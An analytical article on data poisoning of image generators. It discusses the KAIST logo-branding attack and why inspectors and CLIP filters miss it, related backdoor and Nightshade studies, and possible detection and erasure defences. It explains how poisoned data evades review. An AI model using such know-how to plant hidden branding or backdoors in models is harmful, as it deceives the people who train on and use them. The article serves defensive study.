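The near-perfect success rates of the leaderboard and adapter attacks overstate their advantage over the KAIST figure of 45%, because those attacks all depend on a trigger or some other condition in the prompt and the KAIST attack doesn't. Someone could publish a model that adds a logo without a trigger, but users would see the logo in their first few pictures and could delete the model. With a poisoned dataset, they would have to work out that the data was the cause, and might blame the base model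 instead.

Data poisoning makes the most sense against people who train their own models, such as an artist who wants a particular style or a company that refuses to run strangers' weights. The attacker doesn't need to know which base model they use, and a single download of the poisoned dataset can affect many people if whoever trains on it publishes the finished model or runs a service with it.

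### Evidence of real attacks

All the attacks in this section were experiments by researchers. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset. They had looked for it in two datasets by searching for domains that had changed owners and whose images had changed since the dataset came out.

In CC3M, a set of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images. A speculator had bought it and was returning an advertisement in response to every image request. Anyone who downloaded CC3M at that point may have collected some of these advertisements, but there is no sign that the owner was trying to influence a model.

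They found no such domain in LAION-400M, but that search was less conclusive. About 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image, and the researchers examined a sample of a few thousand. They also searched only for purchased domains, so their method would not find a poisoned fine-tuning dataset on a sharing site, where an attacker could most easily reach the ratios that trigger-free branding seems to need.

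## How do the poisoned images pass a check of the dataset?

When people inspected the KAIST images one at a time, they flagged the poisoned ones about as rarely as the originals. But the researchers had picked images that suited their method, and the AI model that repeated the inspection dates from 2024.

### Three stages of editing

Editing thousands of images by hand would take too long, so the method runs automatically. Jang and colleagues first train an image generator to draw the logo, using pictures of it on things like T-shirts and mugs. Without this training, the generator couldn't draw a new company's logo, and the attacker could only paste the same flat copy into every image.

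The program then looks for a place where the logo would fit. The generator makes a trial version of the image with the logo worked in, and a detector finds where the logo appeared. Jang and colleagues treat this as the most natural place for it. In one tarot card, for example, the NVIDIA logo became a crown, while other logos appeared on a chair. Without this stage, the logo could end up across someone's face or floating in the sky. They also tried having GPT-4o choose the place, but it often picked areas where the editing failed, such as animal fur.

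The trial version doesn't work as a training image because small details have changed all over it. In the last stage, the generator redraws only the chosen place in the original image and matches the image's style. Otherwise, a yellow logo could appear in a black-and-white picture. Redrawn logos often come out distorted, so the program then corrects their fine details to keep the poisoned model from learning the distorted version.

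The detector's checks on the edited images confirm that the logo is there but not that it looks natural.

### How similar are the edited images to the originals?

Jang and colleagues compared their edited images with a pasted baseline, in which logos of similar size sit at random places. They used four measures:

- PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much the pixel values differ. Higher means more similar.
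- LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images, and aims to match human judgements of similarity. Lower means more similar.
- CLIP-image compares the numerical summaries that a CLIP model makes of the two images. A score of 1 means that the summaries match.
- The change in CLIP-text is how far the edit moves the score for the match between an image and its caption. Lower means less change.

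| Edited images | PSNR | LPIPS | CLIP-image | Change in CLIP-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney, blended | 24.81 | 0.095 | 0.970 | 0.008 |
| Midjourney, pasted | 20.59 | 0.121 | 0.935 | 0.015 |
| Tarot, blended | 21.17 | 0.102 | 0.967 | 0.008 |
| Tarot, pasted | 18.68 | 0.126 | 0.946 | 0.010 |

The blended images are more similar to the originals on every measure. To see how much more, it helps to convert PSNR back into pixel differences. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

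$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. On the Midjourney set, pasting gives an MSE about 2.6 times as large as blending does. On the tarot set, it is about 1.8 times as large.

The difference from the originals is still well above the attacker's second aim of zero. The average PSNR of 24.81, treated as if it came from one image, corresponds to a typical error of about 15 on the 255-point scale, and the tarot figure corresponds to about 22. By this measure, the blended tarot cards are barely closer to their originals than the Midjourney images with pasted logos are to theirs.

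These results don't show whether anyone would notice the logo. The pasted baseline is also easy to beat, since the logo is added without being fitted into the scene.

All four measures need the original image, which someone checking a new dataset doesn't have. But if the attacker passes off the upload as a copy of a well-known collection, a simple pixel comparison with the original would reveal the edits, however natural they look.

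### Why a caption filter misses the logo

People who build datasets often use CLIP to remove images that don't match their captions. CLIP turns each image and its caption into lists of numbers, and the filter discards the pair if the two lists aren't similar enough. This catches crude mislabelling, such as a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog.

The caption "a backpack on a sunny hill" is still accurate if the backpack has a logo on it. A filter that rejected every image containing an unmentioned object would reject nearly all images. The score also describes the image as a whole, so a small logo has little influence on it.

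The blended logos changed the caption score by only 0.008 on average. A change that small would affect the filter's decision only for pairs already very close to the cut-off. But the pasted logos, which people spotted easily, changed the score by only 0.015 on the Midjourney set and 0.010 on the tarot set. The filter would miss most of those too, so getting past it is poor evidence that the blending is good.

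### The inspection by people and GPT-4o

Jang and colleagues gave each reviewer a mixed batch of 25 poisoned images, all with the same logo, and 25 originals. The reviewers saw the images one at a time and knew that an attacker might have manipulated some of them. They had to decide whether each image was suitable for training, based on its quality, its match with the caption and any signs of manipulation, and give a reason for each rejection.

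The published rejection rates count only the images that reviewers flagged as manipulated. Going by the order of the bars in the chart, the rates were:

| Dataset | Poisoned images flagged | Original images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 0.52% | 0.74% |
| Tarot | 1.50% | 0.97% |

Reviewers flagged the poisoned Midjourney images slightly less often than the originals, so they apparently couldn't tell the two apart. They did slightly better on the tarot cards, but the difference was only about one image in 200. With rates this low, a few decisions could change the result, since a rate of 0.52% could mean, for example, 3 flagged images out of 575.

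The same reviewing procedure easily caught pasted logos, so inattention alone doesn't explain the low detection rates. But reviewers may have noticed some logos without reporting them. They could have seen an emblem on a backpack and thought it belonged there, since real backpacks have emblems. They might also have rejected an image because the logo looked badly drawn but given poor quality as the reason, and the published rate would leave that image out.

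Poisoned images may have been harder to spot in the Midjourney dataset because the originals were also AI-generated. A small, strange symbol probably stands out less in an AI-generated picture, where odd details are common, than in an ordinary photograph.

GPT-4o received the same instructions and questions. It rejected slightly more of the poisoned images than people did, but it wrongly rejected originals at a similar rate. Like the human reviewers, it showed little ability to distinguish poisoned images from originals.

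Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o one image at a time, so it could not detect that the same logo recurred across images. The human reviewers could have noticed, because half of the images in their batch contained the logo. But nobody asked them to compare images, and the low rates suggest that few of them treated the repetition as suspicious. Someone scrolling quickly through a downloaded dataset could easily miss it too.

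### How the choice of images helped the attacker

The inspected images came from the attack experiments and were not a random sample. For the Midjourney set, Jang and colleagues first drew 10,000 images at random, then sorted them by entropy (a measure of visual complexity) and favoured the more complex ones. They left out images in which the logo repeatedly looked unrealistic.

The 0.52% rate therefore applies to images that suit the method, and the rate for a random sample would probably be higher. Jang and colleagues don't report an inspection of unselected images. The tarot set was small, so they had fewer images to choose from, which may be one reason its edited images scored worse on PSNR and reviewers flagged them more often. The cards also have text at the bottom, and any visible damage to it would reveal the edit.

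The method fails on plain images such as snowfields because they have no object for the logo to belong to and no texture to hide its edges. An attacker would struggle to use it on product photographs with white backgrounds or on minimalist drawings. But hidden branding can still work on plain backgrounds with a different method. Sun and colleagues used logos almost the same colour as their surroundings and got their best results on smooth backgrounds.

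The attacker also has to choose between a stronger effect and a lower risk of discovery. As Jang and colleagues acknowledge, a higher poisoning ratio makes the attack more effective but easier to detect. Suppose a reviewer recognises the edit in one poisoned image out of 200, and let $r$ be the poisoning ratio. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample of $n$ images is approximately

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{200}\right)^n$$

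A sample of 100 images has about a 12% chance of containing at least one poisoned image at a ratio of 25%, and about a 39% chance at a ratio of 100%. A reviewer who looked at all 3,000 Midjourney images would find about 4 poisoned images at the lower ratio and 15 at the higher one.

Those few discoveries could be hard to distinguish from the false alarms. At the 0.74% rate for Midjourney originals, the same reviewer would wrongly flag about 17 of the 2,250 clean images in the set with 25% poisoned. Finding a poisoned image would help only if the reviewer looked at the flagged images closely enough to recognise the logo and search for it in other images.

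### Would a current AI reviewer do better?

GPT-4o judged each image without a tool for zooming in. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a newer approach, "thinking with images", in which a model uses such a tool to examine parts of an image. This can reveal details too small to notice in the whole picture, such as a small logo.

A model that can zoom in on an image may still miss the relevant object. *ViRA* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Luna correctly answered 64% to 81% of questions about small details, depending on how much thinking it did first, but its final zoom covered the relevant object in only 46% to 74% of the images. A dataset reviewer has a harder job, because there is no question about a particular object to guide the search and there may be nothing to find.

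Models trained to find local edits are closer to what a checker needs. Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (*Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, 2026) trained a fairly small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to decide whether an image had been edited and to draw a box around the edited area. The model received a higher reward during training when its box matched the true area more closely. On four collections of edited and authentic images, it detected tampering more accurately than the earlier specialised systems they compared it with.

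The KAIST logos are local edits too, so a detector like this might find some of them. But Udayanga and colleagues trained and tested their model on images from the same four collections, and it may be less accurate on an editing method that wasn't in its training data. It might also do worse on the Midjourney set, where both the edited patch and the picture around it come from an image generator.

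General-purpose models have been much weaker at this without help. In *Unlocking the Forgery Detection Potential of Vanilla MLLMs* (2025), GPT-5 scored 1.26 out of 5 for the accuracy of its explanations of edited images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.89. Both scored nearly full marks for readability, so fluency did not indicate accuracy. A structured procedure for examining the images raised the accuracy scores to 3.18 and 3.07. However, GPT-5 did the grading, and these models are now about a year old.

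Newer models still make mistakes about edited pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested ten models on 118 images, each with an essential part of the subject removed. The models often described the missing part as present, apparently relying on how such subjects usually look. They may miss a well-placed logo for a similar reason, since backpacks often carry emblems. But the test removed parts rather than adding them, and the researchers intended such a small set to demonstrate the problem, not to rank models.

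Detectors that judge whether a whole image is AI-generated are less useful for finding poisoned images. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), GPT-5.2 was the best of six models at recognising AI-generated faces, with an average accuracy of 78.8%. On faces made by Gemini 3, the six models averaged 50.4%, about the same as guessing. Even a perfect detector of this kind couldn't separate poisoned images from clean ones in the Midjourney set, because every image in that set is AI-generated.

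None of these studies used the KAIST images, so they don't show how well a current model would do on the original inspection. A model that can zoom in would probably find more badly drawn logos than GPT-4o did. A well-drawn logo is harder to reject, because an emblem on a backpack is suspicious only when the same emblem also appears in other images, on a cake box and a clock tower.

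## Why must the model's ordinary output stay good?

A poisoned dataset may pass inspection, but if the resulting model's pictures are blurred or don't match the prompt, the trainer will discard the model or start looking through the data. The attack therefore needs good benign quality, meaning the poisoned model does its ordinary job about as well as the same model trained on clean data.

The attacker has some leeway because the trainer has no version of the model trained on clean data to compare with, only the base model and an idea of what the dataset should achieve. Poor results also have innocent explanations, such as training for too long, and most trainers would probably adjust their settings before they suspected sabotage. A slight loss of quality is unlikely to expose the attack, but a loss that cancels the benefit of fine-tuning might.

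### Scores with clean and poisoned data

Jang and colleagues measured what a user would want from each dataset. For the Midjourney set, they used the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. For the tarot set, they measured how closely the generated pictures matched the style of the cards.

| Training set | Measure | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | CLIP score | 0.314 | 0.313 |
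| Tarot | Style similarity | 0.880 | 0.872 |

The scores fell by about 0.3% and 0.9%, which nobody is likely to notice by eye. But Jang and colleagues don't give the base model's scores alongside these, so it's hard to say how much the poisoning reduced the benefit of fine-tuning. If clean fine-tuning had raised the CLIP score from 0.312 to 0.314, for example, a fall of 0.001 would be half the improvement.

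They also don't state the poisoning ratio behind these scores. At a ratio of 25%, only about one in ten Midjourney pictures contained the logo, so the average score would hardly change even if the logo made those pictures somewhat worse.

As evidence of image quality, Jang and colleagues show pairs of pictures that a clean and a poisoned model made from the same starting noise. That noise determines much of a picture's layout, so two similar models usually turn it into similar pictures. The published pairs differ little apart from the logo, which suggests that the poisoning didn't affect the rest of the picture. If this is true in general, the poisoned model also keeps the clean model's variety, because each new starting noise still leads to a different picture. But they don't measure the differences over a large sample.

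### What an average can hide

The CLIP score compares each picture only with its own prompt, so it doesn't measure variety. A model that drew the same red backpack every time would still score well on a backpack prompt, although users would soon tire of it. Researchers could test for this by generating many pictures from each prompt and measuring how much they differ, but Jang and colleagues report no such measurement.

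A branding attack could plausibly reduce the variety of the model's images. The attacker needs objects to put the logo on and leaves out plain images such as snowfields, so the model might learn to draw more bags and signs and fewer empty landscapes. If the clean model was trained on the unedited versions of the same selected images, it would not have seen snowfields either, and comparing the two models would not reveal the loss.

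An average can also hide serious damage to a few prompts. If one prompt in a hundred lost 0.10 on the CLIP score and the rest lost nothing, the average would fall by 0.001, the same as in the KAIST result. The prompts most at risk are probably those for a blank surface, such as a plain white T-shirt, or for a different company's logo. The KAIST evaluation prompts describe things like skiers, pizza and a tall clock tower, and include neither kind.

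In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) found this sort of damage in another type of attack, in which the attacker alters the text encoder so that a trigger such as the character "6" makes the picture black and white. Earlier research had found that this attack lowered the average CLIP score only from about 0.30 to 0.28. Chen and Zhu call this apparent harmlessness a "statistical illusion" because general test sets contain very few prompts close in meaning to the attacker's target.

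They therefore tested 120 prompts that asked for black-and-white photographs in various wordings, and 120 similar prompts that didn't ask for that style. None contained the trigger. For each prompt $x$, they generated pictures from the clean and the tampered model with the same random seed and calculated

$$\Delta s(x) = s(x, I_{\text{tampered}}) - s(x, I_{\text{clean}})$$

where $s$ is the CLIP score. On the unrelated prompts the difference stayed near zero, but on the black-and-white prompts it reached −0.10, a fall of about a third. Some prompts that asked for a black-and-white photo produced a colour one. Chen and Zhu explain that the attack pulls prompts with the trigger towards the encoder's representation of "black-and-white photo" while trying to leave all others unchanged, and that this distorts the representation of prompts with similar meanings.

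The damage was much less clear when the target was an object. After an attack that made the trigger produce a dog, prompts about dogs did no worse on average than unrelated prompts. Chen and Zhu argue that the worst-affected dog prompts still suffered, but the evidence is weak. The worst 5% of dog prompts lost at least 0.026, compared with at least 0.023 for the worst 5% of unrelated prompts. At the worst 1%, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

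These results don't show that the KAIST models have hidden damage. Chen and Zhu studied attacks on the text encoder and left poisoning of the U-Net, the part that removes the noise, to future research. A logo is also more like an object than a style because it takes up one patch of the picture, which may limit the harm. But Chen and Zhu's method would test the KAIST models better than an overall average if the prompts included blank surfaces and rival brands. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that testing image generators with a fixed list of prompts makes it difficult to find their systematic failures, and propose a system that actively searches for them.

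### Poisoning that users notice

Nightshade, which uses computed noise to make a model draw the wrong subject, reduces quality much more obviously. Shan and colleagues found that even when a model poisoned against "dog" still drew a dog, the picture was often incoherent. One of their example dogs has six legs. With 25 poisoned images per concept, people rated 40% of the supposedly correct pictures as usable, and with 50 images, 20%. The damage also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" affected "puppy" and "husky".

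Several attackers might target the same model independently. To see what would happen, Shan and colleagues attacked more and more concepts in SDXL at once, with 100 poisoned images for each. They measured the CLIP score and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of image quality for which lower is better:

| Model | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Clean SDXL | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
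| 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 concepts poisoned, pictures were noticeably worse even on prompts that nobody had attacked, such as "a person" and "a painting". With 500, the model produced what looked like noise. No trainer would release such a model, but that serves Nightshade's purpose of discouraging companies from training on artists' work without permission. An advertiser, however, needs people to use the model, so its ordinary output must stay good.

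The amount of poisoned data doesn't explain why the branding attack does so much less harm. Attacking 250 concepts took 25,000 poisoned images and lowered SDXL's CLIP score by 0.09. If Shan and colleagues added those images to the 100,000 clean ones they used to update the model, the poisoning ratio was 20%. In the KAIST trigger-free experiments the ratio was at least 25%, yet the reported fall was only 0.001. The gap is very large, although the scores aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different data and prompts.

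In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for the collapse, which they call "implosion". They studied cross-attention, which links words in the prompt to parts of the picture. In their account, training has to match a map of word meanings to a map of visual features, and each captioned image supplies one link between the two. A poisoned image supplies a false link, for example between "bird" and the features of a chandelier.

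The model can learn a few false links, but each additional poisoned concept makes the two maps harder to match. Ding and colleagues proved this for a measure of difficulty they defined. They conjecture that, past a certain point, no practical model can fit all the links, so it learns a distorted fit that ties ordinary words to meaningless visual features. Their experiments support this across several datasets and models. Poisoned images that still appear to match their captions also cause implosion, but the attacker must poison more concepts.

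A logo doesn't create this conflict between caption and image, because a backpack with a logo on it is still a backpack. The model only has to learn one extra pattern. Ding and colleagues didn't test logos, but their explanation fits the small losses in the KAIST study. It also suggests that an attacker could poison every image in a dataset without ruining the model, as long as the captions still describe the images.

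Ding and colleagues found that existing defences couldn't stop implosion or repair it efficiently, and that the practical remedy was to restore a copy of the model from before the attack. Someone who fine-tuned with LoRA can do this by deleting a small file. If the poisoning becomes obvious, the attacker can therefore lose the whole effect in seconds, even if the trainer never works out what went wrong.

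### The dispute over visible logos

A model can score well and still produce a logo that people notice. Sun and colleagues object that users can see it, so their own attack uses a poisoned model whose logos stay hidden until the user edits the picture.

They tested this with two commercial editing models, one from Google's Gemini family and one of OpenAI's GPT image models:

| Editing model | Edited pictures with a visible logo | Edited pictures whose logo was invisible before the edit |
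|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| GPT | 43.2% | 33.2% |

The average of the last column is the 32.2% that Sun and colleagues give as their main result. They counted only pictures in which the poisoned model had already placed a logo, and they chose edits that suited the logo, such as adding a car for Mercedes-Benz, so the figure is not the share of all edited pictures that would show a logo. If the model placed a logo in 80% of its pictures and one edit in ten suited the logo, the effect would appear in about 2.6% of edited pictures, plus a few in which the logo turned up on something unrelated.

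The hidden logo also lowers the quality of ordinary output. The attack works best on plain backgrounds, so Sun and colleagues first train their model to draw small subjects surrounded by empty space. A prompt for a crowded market would presumably produce a rather empty one. Sun and colleagues report that the CLIP score fell only slightly and still indicated a good match with the prompt. But a picture can match its prompt and still have a composition the user didn't want, and a user who kept getting the same sparse layout might well switch to another model.

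"Invisible" here means the logo fell below a calculated threshold for what an average observer can perceive. Sun and colleagues didn't show the pictures to people. The threshold is probably a reasonable guide for a logo this faint, but it doesn't show how many users would spot the logo on a bright screen or after increasing the contrast.

### Why the Waterloo comparison is not a replication

When Sun and colleagues tried the KAIST approach on their own task, the models generated only the Apple and McDonald's logos, and always visibly. The two studies trained models to do different things, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the replication failed.

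The Waterloo task was to hide logos on plain backgrounds, and the KAIST attacker discards images of that kind. A visible logo counts against the model in the Waterloo comparison, but the KAIST attacker wants the logo to be visible.

The comparison therefore doesn't contradict the KAIST result for FLUX, which came from training images with visible logos. A replication would blend visible logos into varied scenes and count how often the model reproduced them. It would also use logos that the base model can't already draw. Four of the six Waterloo logos belong to famous brands, and the other two are invented designs of a flower and Mount Fuji.

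### Seen but not suspected

A logo that people can't perceive gives a brand no obvious exposure, so the Waterloo attack benefits an advertiser only once the editing model has made the logo visible. The KAIST attack, by contrast, succeeds only if users see the logo and take it for a normal part of the scene. Pasted logos fail at this because they come out looking like a watermark.

Users may not need to notice the logo consciously. Jang and colleagues' sources for the mere-exposure effect include a 1980 study by Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc about preferences for things that people could not recognise having seen. Whether this applies to a small logo in a generated picture is an open question.

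Nobody has tested whether users of a poisoned model overlook the logo, which weakens this reply. Participants in the KAIST study were told that they "must find a logo or a symbol hidden in each image". Their answers show that people can recognise the logo when they are looking for it, but not whether they would notice it while making pictures for their own purposes. A better test would give people a poisoned model without mentioning logos and ask them afterwards whether anything about the pictures seemed odd.

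Repetition makes the logo harder to overlook. If each picture independently has a chance $p$ of containing the logo, the chance that at least two pictures out of $n$ contain it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n - np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

For ten pictures, this gives 28% when the LIR is 10.5% and 98% when it is 45%. A user of the more heavily poisoned model would almost certainly have the evidence after one short session. A lower LIR may therefore serve the advertiser better if people keep the model for months as a result, instead of deleting it on the first day.

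Better image generators could help or hurt the attacker. Jang and colleagues observe that stronger models such as FLUX blend the logo into images more clearly and naturally. A well-drawn logo looks less like an error, but it is also easier to recognise when it appears again.

The KAIST attack leaves the logo in plain view in both the training images and the generated pictures, and relies on it seeming to belong, so that nobody wonders why it is there. The Waterloo attack hides the logo until the picture is edited. After that, the logo is as visible as in the KAIST attack and also has to look natural, which is easier for a Mercedes-Benz badge on a car than on a bag. The attacker's remaining advantage is that the first picture looked clean, so a user who notices the badge may blame the editing model, which only picked up a mark that the user couldn't see.

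## What can detect or remove the effect?

The attack repeats one design across many images, so comparing the images with each other can reveal it. Jang and colleagues consider the only effective defence against their attack to be set-based filtering, which checks many training images together for repeated elements, but they say that most such methods aren't very practical.

Jang and colleagues' evidence is a small demonstration with GPT-4o. The model missed many poisoned images when it checked them one at a time. It did better when it could refer back to earlier images and its own answers, because after flagging a logo as unnatural, it recognised the same logo in later images. Jang and colleagues also joined four images into one picture and asked about all of them together. This often exposed the attack but didn't catch every poisoned image. In the published example, GPT-4o flagged two of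 the four and labelled the other two natural.

The paper gives no detection rate and doesn't report how often GPT-4o wrongly flagged a clean set. It leaves efficient methods to future work because long inputs take a lot of computation.

A batch can reveal repetition only if at least two of its images contain the logo. For batches drawn at random, the chance of that is:

| Poisoning ratio | Batch of 4 | Batch of 16 |
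|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 19% |
| 25% | 26% | 94% |
| 50% | 69% | over 99% |

Four images are therefore too few at a poisoning ratio of 25%, the lowest that Jang and colleagues tested without a trigger. Sixteen would usually be enough, but if the checker joins them into one picture, each image gets fewer pixels than it would in a four-image picture of the same size.

Finding the logo for the first time is the hard part. The checker can then crop it out and use it as the reference copy for a detector like the one that measures LIR. That detector can search the whole dataset without a language model.

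### A filter that needs no first sighting

In principle, software could find the repeated design without knowing what it looks like. It would mark every region that might be a logo or emblem, then turn each one into a list of numbers, as the LIR detector does. It would then group similar regions and look for a large group whose images have unrelated captions.

If $C$ is the set of images in one group and $\tau(y_i)$ is the numerical version of image $i$'s caption, one way to measure how unrelated the captions are is the average difference between them:

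$$\text{spread}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|(|C|-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big(1 - \cos(\tau(y_i), \tau(y_j))\big)$$

A wheel recurs in many images, but mostly under captions about vehicles, so its spread across caption subjects is low. A logo that appears on a backpack, a cake box and a clock tower has a high spread. This measure would work less well against an attacker who uses a subject, such as backpacks, as the trigger, because the captions of all the images with the logo would then mention that subject.

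The computation is manageable for a fine-tuning set. With 20 regions per image, 3,000 images give 60,000 regions and 1.8 billion pairs to compare, which one graphics card can handle. The full Midjourney collection of 1.2 million images would give about 290 trillion pairs, which would require a faster, approximate search. It is possible to find logos in a large collection. *SLANT* (2024) built a bank of logos from CC12M, a web dataset of about 12 million captioned images, and used it to find logos that vision-language models wrongly associate with other things.

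The grouping step is harder because the KAIST method redraws the logo to suit each image. The same design may be yellow in one picture and grey in another, and the software has no reference copies to help it match them. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that even their own detector, which has references, can miss highly stylized logos and report false matches. An attacker could vary the logo further to make grouping harder, but the model would then have a less consistent design to learn.

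False alarms would be common, since many designs recur for legitimate reasons. Web datasets contain many real brand logos, and some, such as Apple's and Nike's, appear in a wide range of scenes. An artist may sign every picture. In a tarot deck, each of the four suits has its own symbol on 14 of the 78 cards, so even an unpoisoned deck contains several designs that recur about as often as a logo planted in a small share of the images.

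A person could quickly sort out many of these cases if the software showed the 50 largest groups, with a few crops from each. Someone who knows the dataset would recognise the signature and the suit symbols, and could then look more closely at any unfamiliar emblem that appears on unrelated objects.

The filter can work even if it misses some poisoned images. If it removes 90% of them and no clean ones, a poisoning ratio of 25% falls to 3.2%, and one of 50% falls to 9.1%. In the DIAGNOSIS experiments, a trigger-free mark had no detectable effect at 5% and only a weak one at 10%. But if every image contains the logo, the ratio stays at 100% however many the filter removes, so the user would have to discard the dataset.

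These are estimates, because no study published since the KAIST paper appears to have tested such a filter on its images.

### Detectors built for triggers

Much recent research on detection focuses on triggers, which trigger-free poisoning doesn't use. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests its defence against five attacks, all of which rely on a trigger, such as "beautiful cat" or an unusual character. The test for each attack uses 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 with the trigger, and part of the score depends on identifying the exact trigger words.

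*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) similarly tries to detect whether a prompt contains a trigger. The person running the check has the model's weights and a small set of ordinary examples for comparison. In a trigger-free attack, there is no suspicious prompt to find. The ordinary examples don't help either, because the poisoned model also draws the logo for ordinary prompts.

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what is needed because it examines the picture as well as the prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture, and the software compares the list with the prompt. Ordinary pictures also contain things nobody asked for, such as a tree in the background, so the software removes from the prompt some of the objects that were drawn correctly, generates new pictures and checks whether the unrequested object is still there.

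This second step reduced the average share of ordinary prompts that the method wrongly flagged from 93% to 15%. The method also caught about 95% of the prompts that contained a trigger. Li and colleagues tested it only on attacks with triggers, using Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The method's standard setting would probably miss a trigger-free logo because it generates five new pictures and requires near-certainty that the object is in all of them. With an LIR of 45%, the chance that five independent pictures all contain the logo is $0.45^5$, about 1.8%. The vision-language model might also leave a small emblem off its list, since the method deliberately ignores minor objects that the model doesn't mention consistently. A version for trigger-free attacks would have to accept an object that appears in only some of the pictures, which would bring back many of the false alarms.

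### How many pictures an auditor needs

Someone who receives a finished model and can't see its training data can still generate pictures and look for the logo. If each picture independently contains the logo with probability $p$, the number of pictures needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The last column of the table gives the number needed to see it at least twice:

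| LIR | Pictures to see the logo once | Pictures to see it twice |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (every Midjourney image poisoned) | about 5 | about 9 |
| 10.5% (a quarter poisoned) | about 27 | about 44 |
| 1% (hypothetical) | about 298 | about 473 |

These numbers assume that the auditor recognises the logo whenever it appears. An auditor who has never seen it could mistake it for an ordinary emblem on a backpack, so the last column is more realistic for an unknown logo. Even two appearances are enough only if the auditor notices that the emblems match.

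The choice of prompts also matters, because bags, signs and cups are places where a logo can appear, while a picture of an empty snowfield is probably of little use to the auditor. The LIRs are averages over eight logos, so a logo that the model draws less often than average would take more pictures to find. If false alarms inflated the 10.5% figure, the auditor would also need more pictures at that poisoning ratio.

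Finding no logo in a sample of pictures only sets an upper limit on the LIR. If an auditor who knows the logo checks 300 pictures and never sees it, the LIR is probably below 1%, but a service that generates a million pictures a day could still put the logo in thousands of them.

### When nobody knows what the logo looks like

An auditor could apply the dataset filter's grouping method to generated pictures. This has some advantages over checking the training data, because the auditor can generate as many pictures as the method needs and use unrelated prompts, which makes any recurring design suspicious.

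Another option is to give the fine-tuned model and its base model the same prompts and look for differences. A logo that both models draw, such as Apple's on a laptop, probably came from the base model's training. If only the fine-tuned model draws it, the fine-tuning data is the likely source.

Software can help compare two generators' pictures. CompCon, presented by Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025), takes rows of pictures that two generators made from the same prompts. It uses a vision-language model to identify candidate visual features that are more common in one row than in the other. It then ranks these features and searches for the kinds of prompt that bring them out. In one comparison, PixArt tended to add flames to pictures for prompts about strong emotions, while the other model didn't.

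To test CompCon, Dunlap and colleagues created 60 artificial differences, such as window blinds that appear in one set of pictures of small rooms but not in the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means a partly correct answer, CompCon's first guess at the feature scored 0.60 on average, and the best of its first five guesses scored 0.68. Finding the features with GPT-4o is cheap, at about $0.50 per comparison.

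A planted logo would be harder to find than these differences. In the test, the added feature appeared in most of the pictures in one set and could be described in a few words. A poisoned model may draw its logo in only one picture out of ten, and a description like "small round emblem" fits many things. CompCon also ranks features by comparing words with whole pictures, and a small patch barely affects that comparison. When it searches for relevant prompts, it generates three pictures per prompt and counts a prompt only if most of them show the difference. At an LIR of 10.5%, about 3% of prompts would be counted.

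*Deciphering Personalization* (2025) describes a similar tool that puts differences between personalized models into words, including some that people don't immediately see. Its comparison of two Stable Diffusion versions found more vibrant colours in the later one. This is a difference in overall style, and neither tool has been tested on a poisoned model.

The base model is also an imperfect reference, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the pictures. A tarot model differs from its base in colour, line and framing, and the logo is one small difference among many. A model trained on clean data in the same style would be a much better reference, but a user who had that data wouldn't need the poisoned set.

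### Cleaning the pictures

Sun and colleagues propose a defence against their own near-invisible logos that doesn't require knowing what the logo looks like. One model finds the plain background areas where their attack hides its logos, and a second model redraws those areas before the picture goes to the editing model. They decided against having a multimodal model search every picture for logos because that would add substantial overhead to editing.

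This succeeded 92.3% of the time when the logo came from a poisoned model and 87.4% of the time when it came from an image service that secretly added the logo to its pictures. When the service made the logo easier to see, the rate fell to 81.4%. The pictures still matched their prompts about as well as before.

The improvement may be smaller than these rates suggest. Sun and colleagues count a success when a vision-language model finds no logo after the cleaning. They explain the lower rate for Apple by saying that the model can draw that logo without a hidden one, which implies that they checked the pictures after editing. But more than half of the edited pictures had no visible logo even without cleaning. If the success rates do describe edited pictures, the defence cut the share with a logo from about 44% to about 8% for the poisoned model, and from 44% to 13% for the image service.

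The defence would do little against the KAIST attack. It redraws plain backgrounds but is designed to keep high-contrast patterns, so a visible logo on a backpack would survive. It also leaves the poisoned model unchanged, so the user has to clean every new picture.

### Erasing a brand from the model

A more lasting remedy would make the model forget the logo. Malarz and colleagues tested existing methods for erasing concepts from image generators to see if they could remove a brand and leave the rest of the picture alone. Their benchmark has 1,759 prompts covering 12 well-known brands. For each method, they measured how often a vision-language model still recognised the brand and how closely the new picture resembled the original one. These are some of the results:

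| Model | Method | Brand recognised before | Brand recognised after | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | UCE | 53.7% | 32.0% | 65.9% |
| SDXL | ESD-u | 58.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDD | 43.7% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | EraseAnything | 69.7% | 57.7% | 71.2% |
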